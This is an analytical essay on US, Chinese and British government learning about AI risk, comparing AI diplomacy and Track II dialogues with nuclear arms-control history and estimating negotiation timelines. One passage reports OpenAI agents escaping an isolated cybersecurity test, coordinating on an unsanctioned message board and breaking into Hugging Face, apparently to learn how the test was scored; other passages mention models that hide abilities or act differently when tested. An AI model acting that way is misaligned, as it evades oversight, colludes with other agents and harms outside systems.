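President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, encouraged open models, which anyone can download and modify.

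The work changed less than the language used to describe it. Under the same plan, CAISI was to examine frontier models for national security risks, and the British institute kept testing these models under its new name.

Trump's reversal shows that the belief had not spread to the party that replaced the previous officials. Like the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, it is weak evidence about whether those officials had been sincere.

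### Software flaws and the Beijing summit

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organizations access so they could repair their systems first. By July, 150 organizations in 15 countries had access, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic had turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned American banks to prepare for large-scale attacks.

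MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point in the effort to restart talks with China. Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. China's foreign ministry then announced that he and Xi had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but did not specify any topics. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors," such as criminals and terrorists.

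This is probably the easiest AI danger for rivals to agree on, because neither has to admit that its own government or companies might cause it. Chinese advisers were thinking more broadly. In an essay published during the summit, CICIR, a leading Chinese foreign policy institute, cited both Mythos and the International AI Safety Report and warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial trouble. The essay was not official policy, but it shows that people who advise Beijing knew about the same event and scientific report.

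Washington's next steps were quick and uneven. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous questions about biology and hacking. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still allowed only approved American users to use Mythos. Officials may have been learning by trial and error, as Stein thought Gorbachev did, or different factions within the government may have prevailed at different times.

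### The July break-in and the White House Accord

That month, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot."

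Officials learned about the break-in within weeks, while American leaders took months or years to understand what had happened during Able Archer. But Cohen's theory of nuclear learning depends on leaders becoming afraid, and Trump apparently did not. ChinaTechNews's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

Trump still signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with leading AI companies on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) In early December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) suggests that companies already effectively need the administration's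 approval before releasing an advanced model.

It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes weeks of growing demands for regulation from prominent people in technology and politics, and congressional elections were due in November. The Accord could be tactical adaptation, like Reagan's early arms talks under pressure from the freeze movement. The administration did set its deadline for auditors a month after the elections, when it might have let the matter drop, but the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, so it was still under pressure.

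### The incident channel and Shenzhen

At a meeting in Manhattan on September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. The earlier talks in Geneva had failed over those controls.

The two governments agreed to the channel within a week, during Xi's visit to Washington. They also formally established the dialogue promised in May. Their announcements are nearly identical, except that the American text refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

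In May the Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian had warned that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and had suggested a way to communicate about incidents. The channel that the United States and China later agreed to set up resembles the 1963 hotline, which was working ten weeks after the superpowers agreed on it. More than seven weeks after the AI agreement, public statements still did not specify who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

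Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On November 10 Bessent set out broader aims for the dialogue with China than he had in May. He hoped the two countries would exchange methods for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between them.

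Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Afterwards Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe any. In its account, China called for keeping AI under human control, as Xi had in his 2023 initiative. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. If he was right, this would extend the 2024 nuclear accord to other weapons. But Voice of America noted that neither government had put the agreement in writing, and an unwritten promise is easy to forget or remember differently. The two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

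### Britain's tipping point

On September 22, 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham, who had become British prime minister in July, planned to broker an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. By the end of September, a group of heads of state had issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models." In reply, Brakel (2026) argued in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* that governments should go further and press companies to restrict the practice at once.

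Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human involvement. On November 30 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that it was bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point." The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that he wants in a "Manchester Compact":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
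- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He relied on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), had written the day before. They said that the prospect of recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months, and that nobody had reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

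The institute also measured the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete by itself. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. American and Chinese officials went two years without formal talks. Over that long, the length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 28-fold at the faster one.

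Burnham had a more immediate reason to worry, because a cyberattack had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline and he thought the attackers had probably used AI. Britain's cybersecurity agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

### Belief, positioning and reversals

Private records of what officials believe are almost entirely missing. The British letter comes closest, but Burnham had the institute publish it the day after it was dated, so the experts who wrote it may have intended it for the public. They wrote that they believed, "though remain highly uncertain," that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them. Burnham read this passage to the committee, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), but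 his office left the uncertainty out of its own statement. He seems to have believed his experts and simplified their message.

Britain's concern has also lasted and spread. Its institute has survived under prime ministers of both main parties, and Burnham's attention has moved from hacking, where the evidence is strongest, to the less certain danger of AI self-improvement. The latest Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million. But that money also pays for cyber defenses and for protecting schools, hospitals and local councils, so we can't tell from it how much the government would spend on loss of control alone.

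Britain also gains prestige as a host and broker, and it has fewer leading AI companies to lose than the United States has. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which delays the step that would require real sacrifices. The British government has probably learned that people could lose control of AI, though it has not yet given up much in response.

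The American case is more surprising, because the same administration that abandoned safety language in 2025 also restricted Mythos, began to vet new models and proposed the incident channel. A change of leadership therefore can't explain its second turn. Nor can a loss of power, since the United States still had the best models. Vetting is a real sacrifice for Trump, because it slows down companies he wants to win. Until Shenzhen, he also acted more worried than he sounded, whereas leaders who are only positioning themselves usually do the opposite.

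The American lesson is narrow, though. It mostly concerns powerful tools in the wrong hands, and officials have applied it mainly to computer security. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the most recent example, a joint statement in which American cyber agencies urged a rapid move to new encryption. The goal of staying ahead of China has not changed, so the American case looks like simple learning. Even that judgment is tentative, given the partial reversal over Fable and the approaching elections.

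China is the hardest to judge because its official language has changed so little. Xi called for human control of AI in 2023 and again in 2026. He may have believed in it all along, but a country that is behind in AI also has reason to want the leading country to hold back. *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that Beijing used that phrase after the September summit, which suggests that China also hoped the dialogue would help it develop AI. A step against its own commercial interests, such as restricting the open models on which Chinese companies have built their business, would be better evidence of concern about risk. China's policy has not clearly changed so far, so there is no shift to attribute to learning.

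Washington and Beijing have correspondingly little shared understanding of AI risk. Both governments accept that humans, rather than AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that an AI incident could cause a dangerous misunderstanding. They have not publicly agreed on what counts as an incident or whether racing each other makes one more likely.

### How long it took

The lags look very short if one starts from recent events, and much longer if one starts from the first serious warnings:

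| Idea | Recent starting point | Official step | Lag | Lag from an earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI could be catastrophic | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 5 months | 9 years (Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, 2014) |
| AI will help attackers break into computers | Mythos, April 2026 | American order on foreign access, June 2026 | 2 months | 8 years (researchers' report on malicious use, 2018) |
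| People must decide on nuclear use | American policy, October 2022 | Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | 2 years | Unclear |
| Rivals should warn each other of AI incidents | Xiao's suggestion, May 2026 | US–China agreement, September 2026 | 4 months | Unclear |

The last column suggests that governments have not become quicker than the nuclear medians of five and ten years, while the fourth suggests that they have become remarkably quick. The last column is probably fairer because Bostrom and the researchers of 2018 had made their warnings clear enough for officials to study, even if the technology did not yet exist to be restricted. As early as 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, the process that Burnham warned about 61 years later.

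The end points also differ. Most of the nuclear end points were decisions about weapons or treaties that bound both sides. Three of the four AI steps are statements or promises, and the fourth is an order that the government partly withdrew within weeks. Historians have also had decades to see which nuclear policies lasted. Anyone assessing American learning about AI at the end of 2024 would have counted Biden's executive order as a success, but it was revoked in January 2025.

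The table also leaves out ideas that governments have not adopted, which tend to be the expensive ones. No government has yet limited how fast companies may use AI to improve AI. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill by two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would let CAISI set such limits. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three AI bills now before Congress, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

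## Whether AI researchers can do what the Pugwash scientists did

The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to tell each other about serious AI incidents. Two years earlier, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice had called for incident reporting and emergency plans. The officials may have taken the idea from the scientists, or it may have been obvious enough that both groups thought of it independently. Historians have the same difficulty tracing Pugwash's influence on governments, although they have had far longer to look for documents.

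### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The scientists in Venice were attending the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS, which the Safe AI Forum organizes. Four computer scientists started the series in 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Gardels compares the series to Pugwash. Bengio, Yao and Russell have signed all five of its statements, and Zhang has signed all but the one from Venice. The details below come from IDAIS and, for the London meeting, from Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

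| Meeting | Other signatories include | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 31, 2023 | Max Tegmark (MIT), Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 10–11, 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying (a former Chinese vice foreign minister), the head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI | "Red lines" against AI that can copy or improve itself unaided, seek power, deceive its makers, or help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
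| Venice, September 5–8, 2024 | Hinton, Fu, Sam Bowman (Anthropic) | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety from developers, and independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 22–25, 2025 | Hinton, Fu, Bowman, a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun | Verifiable red lines, mandatory safety checks, and AI that is safe by design |
| London, 2026 (announced June 3) | Not listed in the announcement | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

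In 2024 the scientists mainly wanted to restrict what developers could build. The London declaration focuses on keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists, and treats loss of control as a future challenge. It warns that within a year, people with little technical skill will be able to carry out some state-level cyberattacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described a similar aim for the official dialogue in May. The scientists may have persuaded officials, or they may have chosen a demand that officials were already likely to accept. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April could also have influenced both groups.

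The organizers report that participants met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings. In Beijing, the participants presented their red lines, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm." Officials are usually polite to famous visitors, so their enthusiasm means little unless policy changes afterwards.

China's language did change slightly. In July 2026 Xi Jinping warned of losing control of AI, apparently for the first time, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. But DigiChina is not sure that he meant what safety researchers mean. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggests a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgment and power.

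Xi had also called for human control in October 2023, before IDAIS first met, and he has his own Chinese advisers. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned that summer that self-improving AI systems could escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*. IDAIS does not list him among the signatories of its first four statements. Xi could therefore have heard the warning without IDAIS, though Zheng may well have read its publications.

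### Brookings, Tsinghua and other channels

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has held Track II talks on AI with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy since October 2019. By June 2026 the two institutions had met 14 times and published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Terminology matters because two governments can easily endorse "human control" while meaning different things.

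Ryan Hass and David Edelman, two American participants who have worked in government, describe the talks in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman says officials rarely have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, and that Track II lets experts explore possible agreements while governments keep "total deniability." Pugwash offered Moscow and Washington much the same.

Some steps the governments later took resemble the participants' advice. Hass called the official talks of 2024 "shambolic" and wanted the governments to agree on an agenda before they met again. In September American officials excluded export controls, which had helped derail those talks, from the discussion. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggested better communication about AI incidents four months before the two governments agreed to it. Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposed extending the 2024 accord on nuclear weapons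 to other strategic systems, and in November Bessent reported an unwritten agreement about military decisions in general.

None of these matches proves much, because officials could have reached any of these ideas by themselves. The evidence for Pugwash is better mainly because Timerbaev revealed that the Soviet Foreign Ministry kept a file of what Americans said there. No insider seems to have published anything similar about the AI talks yet.

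*When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of such dialogues at think tanks and universities. Some are brief visits, such as the six days that three American researchers spent in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026. They argued that both countries should take loss of control seriously, and one presented a method, adapted from intelligence work, for spotting early signs of it. According to *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), the researchers also talked privately with officials. Trump and Xi met about two weeks later. The researchers' visit had no visible effect on the American position, since Bessent's stated aim was to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals.

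Other meetings mix countries or subjects. All four IDAIS founders sat on the steering committee of a scientific exchange in Singapore on May 18 and 19, alongside a Singaporean official and the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Casper and Mindermann led the writing of its report, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). In August the Asia Society, an American organization, and a department of the Chinese Communist Party held Track 1.5 talks in Beijing for about 40 people. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) gives the theme as "constructive strategic stability," apparently in the loose sense of getting along.

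*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), says that Track II statements "have informed" official negotiations. They may have, but the public evidence is mostly that meetings took place and that the statements and official texts use similar wording.

### What helps experts persuade governments

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treats AI researchers as an epistemic community and asks whether they meet five conditions for influence, which he takes from the political scientist Mai'a Cross:

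- The issue is prominent, and officials are unsure what to do about it.
- The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them.
- The issue involves technical systems and respected data, and the experts' goals fit what institutions already value.
- The experts get involved early, or while officials still treat the issue as technical.
- They are credible, and more united and certain than their opponents.

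Belfield thought all five conditions broadly favored AI researchers in 2020. He expected their influence to shrink, though not disappear, as the subject became less new and more political. His study covers mainly the United States and Europe, so it does not show whether the same conditions favor Chinese researchers.

By late 2026 AI was prominent, and officials were still unsure about it. But candidates had just campaigned on it in the American midterm elections, so the early, technical phase was largely over in Washington. The US–China incident channel may be an exception, because the governments had announced it without explaining publicly what counts as an incident, and officials often leave that kind of detail to experts.

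### Agreement and access

Missile defense experts could support their arguments with calculations, and every presidential science adviser at Johnson's 1967 meeting opposed a large system. AI researchers have no comparable calculations and agree less. Lu Chuanying, writing in the Tsinghua collection, gives the example of Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, leading AI scientists who disagree about whether today's large models can lead to AGI.

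In a 2019 article, Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, used Adler's history of arms control to ask what nuclear weapons could teach about military AI. He thought communities of experts could help bring about arms control. But according to Belfield, Maas also doubted in that article whether experts on military AI were united enough to match those behind the ABM Treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) adds that Maas considered software hard to verify. Where verification fails, Maas and others look to shared norms, openness about military plans, and communities of experts.

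Governments may have different priorities even when experts agree. Before a United Nations meeting on AI in 2026, organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI.

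Scientists seem to have easier access to leaders in Beijing than in Washington. IDAIS records two rounds of meetings with senior Chinese officials but none with American ones, and it has never met in the United States. Chinese participants also need high-level approval, as Soviet delegates to Pugwash did. Kyle Chan of Brookings says in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that talks need a "green light from the top in China."

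Some of the Americans who argued against missile defense in the early 1960s, such as Wiesner and Ruina, were government officials at the time. Several of their successors in the AI dialogues, including Hass, Edelman and Kelly, have left government, so although they know how Washington works, they have to persuade the people who now hold their old jobs.

### Who holds the knowledge

Edelman points out that no state has a monopoly on AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies build the most capable AI models and know the most about their behavior. A conference without those companies may lack the best-informed people.

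The lists for the first four IDAIS statements include employees of Anthropic, Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun. Nobody on those lists names OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba as an employer. Ruina could tell Soviet scientists what was wrong with missile defenses because he had supervised the attempt to build them. A professor who has never seen a company's internal tests can't speak about its models with the same authority. The Singapore committee partly fills this gap because it includes the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies.

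Employees of AI companies have bargaining power that the Pugwash scientists mostly lacked. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Belfield attributes such successes partly to a shortage of skilled researchers, which made them hard to replace. Their bargaining power is probably weaker now that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies.

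### Secrecy, export controls and open papers

Few American officials had read the arguments that Soviet scientists learned of at Udaipur in 1964, because Gell-Mann's report was kept in safes. Today American and Chinese researchers publish openly, and Chinese companies release models that Americans can download and study. Nobody has to travel to a meeting to deliver the basic warning about loss of control.

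Researchers can still use meetings to share what their papers leave out. Chinese researchers could read about Mythos but had no access to it, so they could not fully verify its most worrying abilities. Each side also knows about failures in its own systems that it has not published.

This missing knowledge is the hardest to share. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Simple technologies were easier to share than complex ones, which required close technical cooperation and trust because explaining how they worked could reveal sensitive information. An AI company that describes how it contains a dangerous model may likewise reveal what the model can do.

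Export controls make the problem worse. The Soviet Union did not need American parts to build its defenses around Moscow, so Pugwash scientists could discuss missile defense without discussing trade. Chinese AI companies, by contrast, want advanced American chips. When the US government restricts those chips while proposing safety talks, Chinese participants can reasonably ask whether the two policies have the same purpose.

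### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison often say that AI is a general-purpose technology, exists mostly as software, changes quickly and belongs largely to private companies. Hatz accepts these differences but finds that much of the literature does not depend on AI being closely similar to nuclear technology. Writers can use nuclear history to introduce concepts such as deterrence, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

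One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which Moscow rejected as an attempt to preserve the American lead. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded in a 2025 study that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. They also considered a broad agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what "AI stability" means.

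This is a sensible use of the comparison, but the review can't show that nuclear history is a better guide than, say, aviation or biology, because Hatz included only works that engage seriously with the nuclear case. The people who wrote them presumably expected to learn something from it.

The most direct recent appeal to follow the Pugwash scientists is *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory. They argue that diplomats cannot write useful limits on military AI until researchers can define and detect dangerous abilities. They want AI researchers to learn how arms controllers think about verification and deterrence, and to develop tools that both sides would trust.

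A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with equipment that measured neutrons from the warheads. AI researchers have no equivalent test. They can examine a model's internal workings, but not yet well enough to convince every expert that it won't do something dangerous.

Fujimoto and Benz also present arguments against their position. Openness can expose a country's weaknesses, and some critics think arms control is futile while the underlying conflict remains. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal verification system, partly because many private and public laboratories can do the research and most of it also has peaceful uses. Both are also true of AI research. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest confidence-building measures in the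 meantime.

James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, was also asked whether arms control was the right framework for now, and told the Brookings audience, "The short answer is no." He said the countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data, and he preferred standards and guidelines. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures because they don't limit anyone's AI and involve no verification. Researchers who want to help now would probably achieve more by defining what counts as an incident than by drafting a treaty.

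### Reasons for optimism

AI researchers can stay in much closer touch than Doty's group, which went about three years without close contact in the 1960s. Brookings and Tsinghua have averaged about two rounds of talks a year, and the participants can exchange drafts in seconds. But faster communication between experts helps only up to a point, because their governments may still be slow to change position. Millionshchikov accepted the argument against missile defense within months of hearing it, but his government took years.

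Many of today's researchers also have similar training. Yao taught for years at American universities before he moved to Tsinghua, and scientists from both countries attend the same conferences. As a result, researchers today are less likely than Millionshchikov and Ruina were to think the interpreter has made a mistake.

The meetings also share many members, which helps trust survive when governments quarrel. But this overlap makes the meetings' statements weaker evidence, because a sixth statement by the same founders would not show that agreement had spread. Xiao reports that many experts on both sides have similar worries about AI, whatever their politics. She is well placed to know, but people who join safety dialogues are already more worried than most.

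### Disagreement, money and suspicion

Researchers' open disagreement about the danger gives officials an excuse to wait, and leaders can choose the experts they like, as Levy warned. However, researchers who disagree about how far off AGI is can still agree on a useful safety test and want to know whether it works. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges on models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and on building enclosures that can hold them.

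Gardels argues that only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can balance the companies' money and governments' security fears. Such people are scarce because those who know the newest models best usually work for the companies that sell them. An expert who has a stake in the matter can still be believable when what they say goes against their own interest, as Ruina was on missile defense. By the same reasoning, an AI company's report of its own failure is more convincing than its warning about a competitor's model.

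Suspicion between the governments may be harder to overcome. Lonergan notes that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins." *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports accusations of AI theft even as the two sides discussed warning each other of danger. Xiao complains that Washington increasingly treats AI as a race to win. To someone who shares that view of Washington, an American who recommends caution may seem to be trying to slow China down.

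Some American arguments for talks encourage this view. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials recommend safety talks because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade a skeptical senator, but Chinese security officials can also read it.

Sharing safety research could also backfire even if everyone acts in good faith. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety work sometimes increases the overall risk, because developers respond by releasing immature systems sooner. Closely matched competitors are also especially dangerous in the model. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only about 3 percent on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year.

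Edelman answers that the talks have never depended on trust. Each country has its own reasons to fear an accident or a terrorist attack. Because of this, researchers can offer methods that each side can use independently. If Americans describe a way to find out whether a model hides its abilities during tests, a Chinese laboratory can try it on its own models and keep the results private. The laboratory would learn something even if the Americans had hoped to slow it down.

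## How much time faster learning could save

A laboratory that learns a useful safety test from a foreign rival can try it the next day, but governments take longer to act, and better information would remove only part of the delay. Historians can date the main steps toward the ABM Treaty fairly well, so we can estimate how much of the delay in that case better information could have removed.

### The hundred months before the ABM Treaty

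American scientists put their case against missile defense to Soviet colleagues at Udaipur in January 1964. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty 100 months later.

| Period | Months | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Udaipur (January 1964) to the agreement to hold talks (July 1, 1968) | 53 | Doubts in both governments, the Soviet lag in missiles, Vietnam |
| Agreement to the first session (November 17, 1969) | 17 | Czechoslovakia, a new American president |
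| First session to the treaty (May 26, 1972) | 30 | Bargaining over what to limit |

The date when the argument reached Soviet leaders is less certain. Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* dates the first American proposal to the Glassboro summit in June 1967, but Kosygin already knew the argument by then. His government had been ready to explore limits since March 1966.

If a perfect network had convinced every leader in both capitals within days of Udaipur, they might have agreed to talk at once, saving up to 53 months. The other 47 months had little to do with ignorance. The invasion of Czechoslovakia halted the plans for talks in August 1968. On January 20, 1969, the day Nixon took office, the Soviet foreign ministry said it was willing to discuss limits, according to Russian Life (2007). The talks opened ten months later. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press)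 describes SALT as a tactical part of Nixon's wider strategy toward Moscow, so he had reasons to choose when to start talks.

The bargaining was slow partly because the two forces were so different that negotiators had no obvious way to say how many of one weapon equaled another. The Soviet Union had more and heavier land-based missiles, while the United States led in warheads and long-range bombers and had allies overseas to defend. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the Soviet Union went from about 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles to about 1,500 during the talks, and by then it had quadrupled its submarine launchers. If the two governments had reached the 1972 freeze sooner, they could have set it at a much lower level.

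Fifty-three months is a generous estimate of the time faster learning could have saved, because the Soviet government was ready to explore limits after 26 months. It spent the other 27 waiting on a divided American government, insisting that the talks cover offensive weapons, and objecting to the Vietnam War. The Pugwash scientists were also active throughout, so the 53 months are the delay that remained after they had done what they could.

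The estimate may be too low in one respect. Before 1972, researchers did a great deal of work on how to check compliance with an agreement without entering the other country, and both of that year's agreements relied on their methods. If experts had also worked out in advance how to compare different kinds of forces, the bargaining might have gone faster. Providing that kind of help may be easier than persuading leaders.

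### The same calculation for AI

Some experts in the United States and China already accept that the two countries should limit how far AI systems may build more capable AI systems without human control. Scientists at the Beijing meeting of IDAIS named this as a red line in March 2024, but they have not agreed on a rule that either government could check.

The optimistic column below mostly uses the fastest precedents available. In the pessimistic column, everything takes as long as it did with missile defense. Both start in December 2026.

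| Step | Optimistic (months) | Pessimistic (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on both sides accept a rule that can be checked | 3 | 36 |
| Both governments agree to negotiate about it | 4 | 17 |
| Talks open | 1 | 17 |
| Negotiators reach an agreement | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 16 (April 2028) | 100 (April 2035) |
| Total if the first two steps took no time | 9 (September 2027) | 47 (November 2030) |

The figure of three months for the experts is a guess, about half the time Millionshchikov took to decide that the American argument was "not so crazy." The four-month figure is the time from Xiao Qian's suggestion about AI incidents to the agreement on a channel for reporting them. Talks could open within a month because the two governments already have a dialogue. The eight-month figure is the time from the Cuban missile crisis to the hotline agreement.

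The optimistic total is probably too optimistic, because the hotline and the incident channel required almost no sacrifice, whereas a limit on AI research would demand a great deal from both countries. The outcome could also be worse than the pessimistic total, since the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force.

### When AI may outperform people at most work

Whether these totals are short enough depends on how soon AI becomes dangerous, and forecasters disagree by decades. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

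The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey in April and May 2026. The survey asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs at most five times as much as human labor. The median AI expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80 percent and, if it does happen, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, said 2047.

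The panel's recent record is a reason to expect AGI earlier than that. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In October, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies slightly faster. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. Todd writes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

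The shorter forecasts have problems too. Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that replaces human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November forecast relies heavily on a single METR estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as AI's historical rate. METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. AI that does well on tests may still be years from taking over whole occupations.

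If Lifland and colleagues are right, an agreement in April 2028 would probably come too late to govern the first superhuman AI researcher. If the experts' median of 2050 is right, even an agreement in 2035 would leave 15 years to spare. Faster learning makes the difference only if the dangerous systems arrive after the date when it would produce an agreement but before the date when an agreement would come without it. With fast politics, that period runs from September 2027 to April 2028, and with slow politics, from November 2030 to April 2035.

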